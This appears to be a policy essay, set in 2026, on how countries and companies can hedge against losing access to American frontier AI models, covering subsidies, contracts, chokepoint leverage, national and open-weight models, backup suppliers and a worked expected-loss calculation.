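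Subsidizing a developer's power would cost a government little. A 100-megawatt site running all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, so a subsidy of $30 per megawatt-hour comes to about $26 million, or $6 for each of the 4.3 million users. But the subsidy would also be worth little to the developer. Anthropic is paying $10 billion over six years in Norway, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic signs USD 10 billion computing deal with Volta Infra*. That is about $1.4 billion a year per 100 megawatts, so the subsidy would cut the bill by only about 2%, and a developer won't promise much in return for that. While chips and power are short, a site with a grid connection ready now is probably a better offer.

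Power prices can still determine whether a project goes ahead. *Introducing Stargate UK* described a plan to run OpenAI's models on British hardware for public services, finance and national security. OpenAI would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, enough for nearly 700,000 heavy users on the same assumptions. It paused the project that April, citing regulation and energy costs (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs*, 2026).

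### What a contract is worth in a cut-off

Suppose Anthropic had guaranteed Norway access to its models, and the Commerce Department then repeated the June order. Anthropic would have to obey. Having the servers in Norway wouldn't help, because the order covered foreigners wherever they were. Norway could claim compensation if the contract allowed it, or cut off power to the servers. Cutting the power would hurt Anthropic, especially during a shortage, but it wouldn't restore Norwegians' access to the model.

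The threat of stranded investment might deter Washington from giving such an order, but one site is too small to have that effect. If the order came two years into a six-year deal on the Tydal terms, about $5.5 billion of payments per 100 megawatts would remain, compared with about $895 billion in Anthropic's total purchase commitments and leases. Commerce issued the June order even though it put all of Anthropic's foreign sales at risk.

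Deterrence would work better if countries acted together. Ten countries hosting a gigawatt each at Tydal's price would have contracts worth over $800 billion in total, and the American companies involved would lobby hard against restrictions. Lobbying takes time, so stranded investment is more useful against a slow change of policy, such as a rule that puts American customers first, than against a sudden order delivered by letter.

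Ownership of the building also matters. If a local company has paid for the site and the American developer only rents it, the host country may bear much of the loss. A government that wants a deterrent should prefer sites built with American money, even if a leading local company would like the business.

A contract is more useful against the milder risks on Leicht's list. It could reserve capacity at busy hours, limit price rises and require notice before a developer withdraws an old model. A developer can keep ordinary commercial promises like these without the US government's permission.

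### What governments have actually signed

The prominent agreements that governments published in 2025 and 2026 contain no enforceable guarantee of access to a frontier model. Private contracts may contain better terms, but outsiders cannot check them.

Britain has signed the most agreements. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers public services, infrastructure and safety research. Two months later, Britain signed the Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States, set out in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*. Leicht described that deal as stalled by February. Australia signed its agreement with Anthropic on 1 April (Australian Government, 2026), six days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, whose launch partners were all American.

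| Agreement | What it covers | How firmly it binds |
|---|---|---|
| UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | AI adoption, infrastructure, safety research | "voluntary, not legally binding" |
| US and UK, September 2025 | Joint research, AI exports, work between the two testing institutes | No "legally binding obligations"; either side may leave |
| Stargate UK, 2025 | OpenAI models on British hardware | OpenAI "will explore" taking capacity |
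| Australia and Anthropic, April 2026 | Safety exchanges, skills, infrastructure | "not intended to have legal effect" |

Such wording gave Britain little protection. The Technology Prosperity Deal includes "advancing the partnership" between CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, and the OpenAI memorandum mentions expanding work with the institute. Yet in late September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and others to stop giving the institute their models, on the grounds that American models should have their first safety checks in America. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper report drawing on The Telegraph and Politico, says the companies did not object and Anthropic restricted the institute's work on Mythos 5.1.

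Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Washington reversed the decision within weeks. Britain could not enforce the written agreements. It probably mattered more that Britain's institute was useful, since it had helped test the safeguards on Fable 5.

RUSI notes that Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud operations in Europe. This is the nearest thing to a guarantee, but it covers Microsoft's cloud rather than another company's model, and a lawsuit could easily take longer than the 18 days the June order lasted.

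Governments are still seeking firmer assurances of access. The European Commission's July action plan aims to create "structured mechanisms" for secure access to advanced AI, according to GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. In November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration under Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains. The declaration sets up five working groups to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. Protecting American technology may make Washington more willing to share it, but doesn't commit Washington to doing so.

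### Leverage from chokepoints

Some countries control things that American AI companies need. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits on chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the most advanced chips, and the Gulf states have capital and energy. In principle, a government could withhold these unless its people got access to the models.

A Dutch embargo on ASML's chipmaking machines would work slowly. If deliveries stopped tomorrow, existing factories would keep making chips, and American developers might not feel the loss for a year or more. Anthropic, by contrast, shut down Fable 5 in under seven hours. An embargo would also worsen the worldwide chip shortage, and Dutch customers would be among those competing for what was left. Taiwan has even less room to threaten Washington, because it relies on American military support.

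According to Chicago Policy Review, none of these chokepoints amounts to a complete AI industry. It also expects the US government to try harder to build a domestic alternative to a foreign supplier as that supplier becomes more indispensable. Countries with this leverage would therefore do best to use it quietly to get something specific, before anyone has to carry out a threat.

The European Union's other source of leverage is its market. Under the AI Act it can demand access to models that pose systemic risk and impose fines of up to 3% of global revenue or €15 million on companies that refuse, according to Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency*. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. But only the regulator gets access, and a developer facing large fines might launch later in Europe.

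The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in using money to secure access, pledging $1.4 trillion to its partnership with the United States. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* reports that the first advanced Nvidia chips had arrived by May 2026, and that in July the United States moved the country into A:5, an export-control category for trusted partners. It also reports that a 5-gigawatt AI campus is under construction in Abu Dhabi, with the first 500 megawatts due this year.

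In return, the Emirati company G42 is piloting a system that tracks every token on its AI cluster, so that American officials can check who is using the chips. G42's earlier agreement with Microsoft binds the Emirati side to terms on security, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, but doesn't promise it access to a model.

The American and Emirati governments will regulate access to the campus's computing power and reserve it largely for American cloud companies, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1*. G42 is building the campus, so Abu Dhabi could bear much of the loss if it went unused. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* also describes matching Emirati investment in American data centres, which gives Washington some leverage over the Emirates. Despite these investments, the June order covered Emiratis along with everyone else.

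### Home-grown models

A national model is the only option that lets a country decide what the next version will be. The British project that BAE Systems and Thales UK have joined is still at the design stage. The EU's new technological sovereignty package supports European open-source tools and proposes a Cloud and AI Development Act to build more infrastructure. At Évian, President Macron called for cooperation among democracies but also promised more money for French AI in case that cooperation failed (Newsday, 2026).

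None of these comes close to the roughly $500 billion that Leicht thinks an allied frontier project would need. Uppsala University (2026) estimates that Europe has about a tenth of America's working AI compute and expects a large gap to remain through 2030. Its case for a multinational project rests partly on distributed training, in which data centres in different countries train one model together. This would only pool Europe's existing chips. Nobody has yet shown that the newest methods work for the largest frontier models.

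Europe might be able to train a competitive model with a tenth as much compute as the United States, because several developers share the American total and use much of it to serve customers. But if Europe put most of its chips into training one model, it would have few left to run that model.

Mistral is Europe's best example of a homegrown AI developer, but not a very encouraging one. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen told The Decoder that it had "fallen far behind" in two years. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen thinks Europe needs several developers anyway, because a single company might stop publishing its model weights.

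Leicht mainly objects that such projects fail slowly. A government that has spent several hundred million on a national model will be tempted to wait another year, and then to make its hospitals and ministries use the model. He says French officials already spend the first five minutes of meetings trying and failing to log in to a French substitute for Zoom, then switch to the phone.

A domestic model can be useful insurance without reaching the frontier, but it has to offer something that a free open-weight model doesn't. Amazon's open-weight Ergo is about six months behind the frontier. If the British model turns out weaker than that, its buyers will be paying for control over the training data and for a team that can build a successor. The armed forces may think this is worth the money, but most companies won't.

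### Relying on open weights

Open-weight models are by far the cheapest option. At the rental prices given earlier, a hundred servers that can run Kimi K3 would cost about $50 million a year, one ten-thousandth of Leicht's estimate for a frontier project. Singapore has gone as far as building its national programme on Alibaba's Qwen, while its companies still buy American models.

Many customers have made the same choice without any government plan. ORF Middle East reports that Chinese models' share of weekly tokens on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many models, rose from under 2% in October 2024 to over 45% in April. OpenRouter attracts programmers who shop around, so the share is probably lower elsewhere.

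ORF Middle East warns that users of Chinese open-weight models exchange one dependency for another. They can run the weights themselves but can't see the training data, so they may inherit a bias or a hidden backdoor. Beijing may also have more control over AI developed in China than they expect. In April it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore. It could issue similar orders about future versions of Qwen.

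### Britain, the Emirates and Kenya

Britain can try all four strategies, but none would be easy. High energy costs make it a less attractive place for data centres, and it has no chokepoint in the AI supply chain like the Netherlands' ASML. Its best asset is the AI Security Institute, which American developers find useful. Britain would probably do best to negotiate alongside other allies, keep open-weight models ready for essential services, and treat building its own model as a defence project.

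The Emirates can offer sites and power on a scale Britain can't. OpenAI's first 200 megawatts there could serve over 8 million heavy users on the earlier assumptions, in a country of about 11 million people, if Emiratis were allowed to use all of it. The country can also afford its own models and already has one, Falcon. But its ambassador has assured Washington, "We are not hedging", which makes a large move to Chinese models awkward.

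Kenya has little to bargain with. A developer short of chips would lose little by dropping Kenyan customers, and a 100-megawatt data center would be a heavy load for the country's grid. Kenya can still buy ordinary American models on the usual terms, and run open-weight models for work that can't be interrupted. Regional projects such as UlizaLlama in Africa and Latam-GPT in Latin America can adapt models to local languages for a small fraction of what a frontier model costs. Several poorer countries could share servers. Huawei is already marketing DeepSeek to African and Latin American customers, so Kenya may get a Chinese offer well before an American one.

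### Does hedging provoke restrictions?

A country that prepares for a cut-off by adopting Chinese models may make one more likely. If its ministries use them widely, American officials may worry about what else it shares with China, and Washington might then withhold its best models. ORF Middle East expects governments and companies that adopt Chinese models widely to face the kind of scrutiny that buyers of Huawei's network equipment did.

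The events of 2026 only partly support this objection. The June order treated loyal customers and hedgers alike, so loyalty did not protect countries from a hurried decision. The Emirates' promotion in July suggests that loyalty may help when officials have time to choose between countries. But Britain regained its testing rights while preparing to call for international regulation of AI, according to Butcher, even though President Trump had complained about "globalist" interference.

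Hedging can also reduce the temptation to use access as leverage, because a threat to cut off Claude is less effective against a country that can manage without it. The US administration can hardly object to every kind of hedge, since it has criticised Europe, according to Axios, for not having a strong AI industry of its own.

How a country hedges against losing access matters more than whether it hedges at all. A hospital in Lyon can keep an open-weight model on its own servers, as American companies do themselves. Putting Huawei's chips in the same data centre as Nvidia's would give Washington a genuine security concern, and threatening to restrict ASML's exports would invite retaliation. Governments can start by hosting open-weight models locally, which is also the cheapest hedge, and need not present this as a move toward independence from the United States.

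## What firms that depend on these models can do

A software company in Lyon can choose its suppliers, negotiate its contracts and build its software to keep working without a particular model, though it has no supply-chain chokepoint or power station to bargain with. Which of the three measures helps most depends on why the company loses access and how much warning it gets.

### How firms have lost access

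In the best-documented case, an AI company restricted a customer's access without any government involvement. Windsurf, an American start-up, sold a tool that helps programmers write code, and by April 2025 it was earning about $100 million a year. In May, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose most of its direct access to Claude, according to Ramzanali and Rajan's *AI Neutrality* (2026). Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it "would be odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*. He also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

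Windsurf lost Claude, one of its most important models, over a planned purchase by OpenAI that was never completed. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, another start-up bought what was left of the company, and by November the tool offered Claude again.

Cursor, a larger coding company, got much more warning. SpaceX bought it in August 2026 for $60 billion in shares, and OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed to stop supplying its models on 12 November, the latest date the contract allowed. It said it could not trust SpaceX to keep to OpenAI's terms because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them.

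A supplier can also limit access for companies that get its models through another firm's product. In January 2026, Anthropic restricted the use of Claude by Musk's xAI, which was getting it through Cursor.

Under its 2025 rule on Chinese-owned firms, Anthropic can refuse a company because of who its shareholders are. Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese companies, and the rule extended that refusal to their subsidiaries abroad. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) is therefore not quite right to call this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports that the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

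A clarified version took effect on 12 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) explains that it covers control as well as majority ownership. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a start-up in Singapore. The Chinese company's indirect stake in the start-up is only 36% (60% of 60%), but it can control the start-up through the holding company. A founder should therefore check the model supplier's terms before accepting a large investment or selling the company.

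Other losses are usually milder. Anthropic's peak-hour limits in the spring reduced how much customers could use the same service. Its removal of Claude Code from cheap plans, which The Pragmatic Engineer tentatively links to the same shortage, effectively raised the price for anyone who had to upgrade. Developers also retire models. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after launching it.

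The June order came with the least warning. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and customers had even less time to prepare.

| Cause | Case | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Government order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | About 90 minutes, to Anthropic |
| Reported sale to a competitor | Windsurf, June 2025 | 5 days |
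| Sale to a competitor | Cursor, August 2026 | 76 days |
| Owner's nationality | Anthropic's clarified rule, October 2026 | 35 days |
| Retired model | GPT-4.5, April 2025 | 3 months |

A company with 76 days to respond can rewrite some of its software and look for a new supplier, but one with 90 minutes can only use a substitute it has already set up.

### Knowing who uses the model

The June order also left unclear whether a customer might break export law by sharing a model with its own staff. The letter was addressed to Anthropic, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the licence requirement covered re-exports and transfers within a country as well as exports. Lawyers therefore advised customers to find out which people and programs could access the two models.

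A list of accounts may not show everyone who uses a restricted model. For example, a company in Boston might have no Claude accounts for its foreign staff, but use an automated reviewer that sends submitted code to the newest Claude model. If a contractor in Kraków submitted code on 9 June, when Fable 5 became the newest model, she would have been using a model that the government restricted three days later, even though nobody at the company had decided to give her access to it.

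Greenberg Traurig recommends that a company search for every internal tool, automated agent and test system that can call a restricted model. The search should include aliases, which are labels such as "latest" that can point to a different model after an update, and fallback rules, which send a request elsewhere when the first model fails. The company should then work out which employees, contractors and affiliates can use those systems, and ask its vendors whether their products might keep sending requests to a suspended model. It should also record when it stopped using the model and what it used instead.

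Switching to another model can create problems. A hospital may have validated only one model for summarising patients' notes, or promised patients that their data would stay with a named supplier. Greenberg Traurig advises checking such commitments before rerouting any work. A hospital can't do that properly in 90 minutes, so it should approve a backup model in advance.

Fable and Mythos have not needed an export licence since 30 June, so for most customers this work is now a precaution. It is still useful because the same inventory shows which products will fail when a developer retires a model or ends a contract. A list of employees' nationalities is more sensitive, so a company may prefer to record only who has access to each model until an order makes nationality relevant.

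### Keeping a substitute ready

Having a second supplier helped Windsurf keep its product working when it lost direct access to Claude, but some customers still left. Windsurf cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter, and customers could still use Claude by entering their own API key. Ronald Mannak, a start-up founder, told TechCrunch that he had moved to Cursor to use Claude 4 more easily, as The American Bazaar reports. Unlike Windsurf, Cursor and two other competitors had direct access to Claude 4 from its launch, according to Tech.az's *Anthropic has limited direct access to Claude AI models*.

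Letting customers use their own keys costs a firm little, but customers then have to pay the developer separately, and some features may stop working. Several of Cursor's most convenient features, for example, depend on model access that runs through Cursor itself (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*). A customer's own key also won't help if the government has ordered the developer to shut the model down.

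A company can make switching models easier by putting a layer of software between its products and the models, so that programmers change one setting instead of editing every program. But prompts, tools and automated checks that suit Claude may work badly with Gemini. The company could keep a few hundred examples of its real work and run them on the backup model every month, to learn whether the backup is good enough before it is needed. If the company buys the connecting layer from an outside gateway, it also depends on that gateway, which may now need OpenAI's approval.

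An open-weight model is the only backup that no supplier or government can switch off. At the late-November prices given earlier, renting one server that can run Kimi K3 would cost about $25,000 for 18 days. But the company might not find a server if thousands of other firms wanted one at the same time. A small standing contract with a hosting company would help, and so would regularly using the model for easy work.

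Cursor has gone further by developing its own models, which few companies can afford to do. In July it launched Grok 4.5 with Musk's SpaceXAI and included it in every plan. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) gives this as a reason why OpenAI's leverage is "thinner than it looks".

### What a contract can promise

Cursor had 76 days' notice because its contract provided for it. A company negotiating a similar agreement could ask for a longer period, and for a change-of-control clause that applies only if one of a few named competitors buys the company. It should also ask for access to models released during the notice period. OpenAI said it would not supply Cursor with its next model, Astra, which it released on 3 September. So for the last ten weeks of the notice period, Cursor would be offering older OpenAI models than its competitors.

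The contract could also limit price rises and guarantee that the developer won't retire a model before a set date. Large customers have the best chance of getting such terms, while a small start-up will probably have to accept the standard ones. European law is not much help either. Constantin notes that the EU's cloud-switching rules protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

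Firms can reserve capacity by paying for a fixed amount of computing whether or not they use it. This protects them against slow service and tighter limits at busy times, but wastes money if their demand falls. It does little for a customer the supplier no longer wants. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for Claude capacity, but it still lost its access.

No private contract can override a government order. RUSI quotes Microsoft's promise to contest orders against its European cloud, but that promise would probably not have applied in June to customers who bought Claude through Microsoft, because Commerce ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models and Microsoft's cloud could keep running without them. Customers might gain more from a developer's promise to apply immediately for an export licence on their behalf, since in June Commerce let some approved organisations regain access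 before everyone else.

### What a backup is worth

A rough calculation can help a company decide how much to spend. All the figures here are invented, apart from the 18 days, which is how long the June order lasted. Suppose the company has a 20% chance each year of losing its model for 18 days, and each day costs it $50,000:

expected yearly loss = 20% × 18 × $50,000 = $180,000

Suppose a second supplier costs $60,000 a year, including the staff time needed to test it. Switching takes a while and the backup model is a little worse for the job, so it prevents only 80% of the loss. It saves an average of $144,000 a year, or $84,000 after its cost.

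The 20% is the least certain figure, since there has been only one such order. The backup pays for itself if the yearly chance is above about 8%. A manager can't calculate that chance but may still have a view on whether it is higher or lower than 8%.

The $84,000 figure also depends on the second supplier always being available when the first one isn't. If the two suppliers' cut-offs were unrelated, and each had the same 20% yearly chance, an 18-day gap at the first would overlap with one at the second only about 2% of the time. A common cause makes an overlap much more likely.

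| Share of cut-offs in which the backup fails too | Average yearly saving | After the $60,000 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $141,000 | $81,000 |
| 50% | $72,000 | $12,000 |
| 80% | $29,000 | −$31,000 |

OpenAI and Anthropic are subject to the same government, so an order against one could easily extend to the other. The June order did not, but two weeks later OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A chip shortage can also affect both companies, and if Claude went offline, many of its customers would try to move to OpenAI at the same time. Two American suppliers might also both refuse to serve a company because its majority owner is Chinese.

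A second American supplier is good protection if the first raises its prices, retires a model or quarrels with the firm, but an open-weight model is better protection against a government order. If the open-weight model prevented only half of the loss but was always available, it would save $90,000 a year before costs, which is more than a second supplier would save if half of the cut-offs affected both suppliers.

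The example probably overstates how much the June order harmed most firms. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and Opus 4.8 remained available throughout. An order covering every Claude model, or a model that customers had relied on for a year, would do far more damage.

The average also doesn't show how bad one year could be. A bank could absorb the full $900,000 loss in the example, but a start-up with $500,000 in cash could not, so the start-up might sensibly pay for a backup that costs more than it saves on average.

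### Who has most to lose

A furniture maker that uses Claude for its correspondence can switch models with little trouble. The risk is greatest for firms whose customers choose a product for the quality of its AI, particularly foreign start-ups competing with American companies that get new models earlier.

Suppose a start-up in Berlin got each new Claude model 63 days after its rival in Austin. The public waited that long between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days later, so the two companies would have had the same Claude model for only the last six of those days. A second American supplier with the same delay wouldn't help, and an open-weight model would probably be further behind.

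Foreign customers don't currently face such a delay for general-purpose models, though security start-ups outside the trusted-access programmes are already at a similar disadvantage. A start-up in that position can compete on something other than the model, such as knowledge of German regulation or better service for small firms.

American start-ups run a similar risk when their supplier is also their competitor, as with Windsurf, whose tool competed with Claude Code. Ramzanali and Rajan warn that a developer can also slow a rival's service, which is harder to detect than a cut-off. They propose a neutrality rule, modelled on those for telephone and broadband networks, that would bar developers from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers in access, speed, price or quality.

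They say the rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. It might not have preserved Cursor's access, because OpenAI could argue that a customer whose owner has broken OpenAI's terms is not similar to other customers. The proposal also makes exceptions for security risks and for the AI efforts of adversarial nations, so a developer could probably still refuse many Chinese-owned firms. The rule wouldn't help the start-up in Berlin if the US government, rather than the developer, decided that Americans should get each model first.
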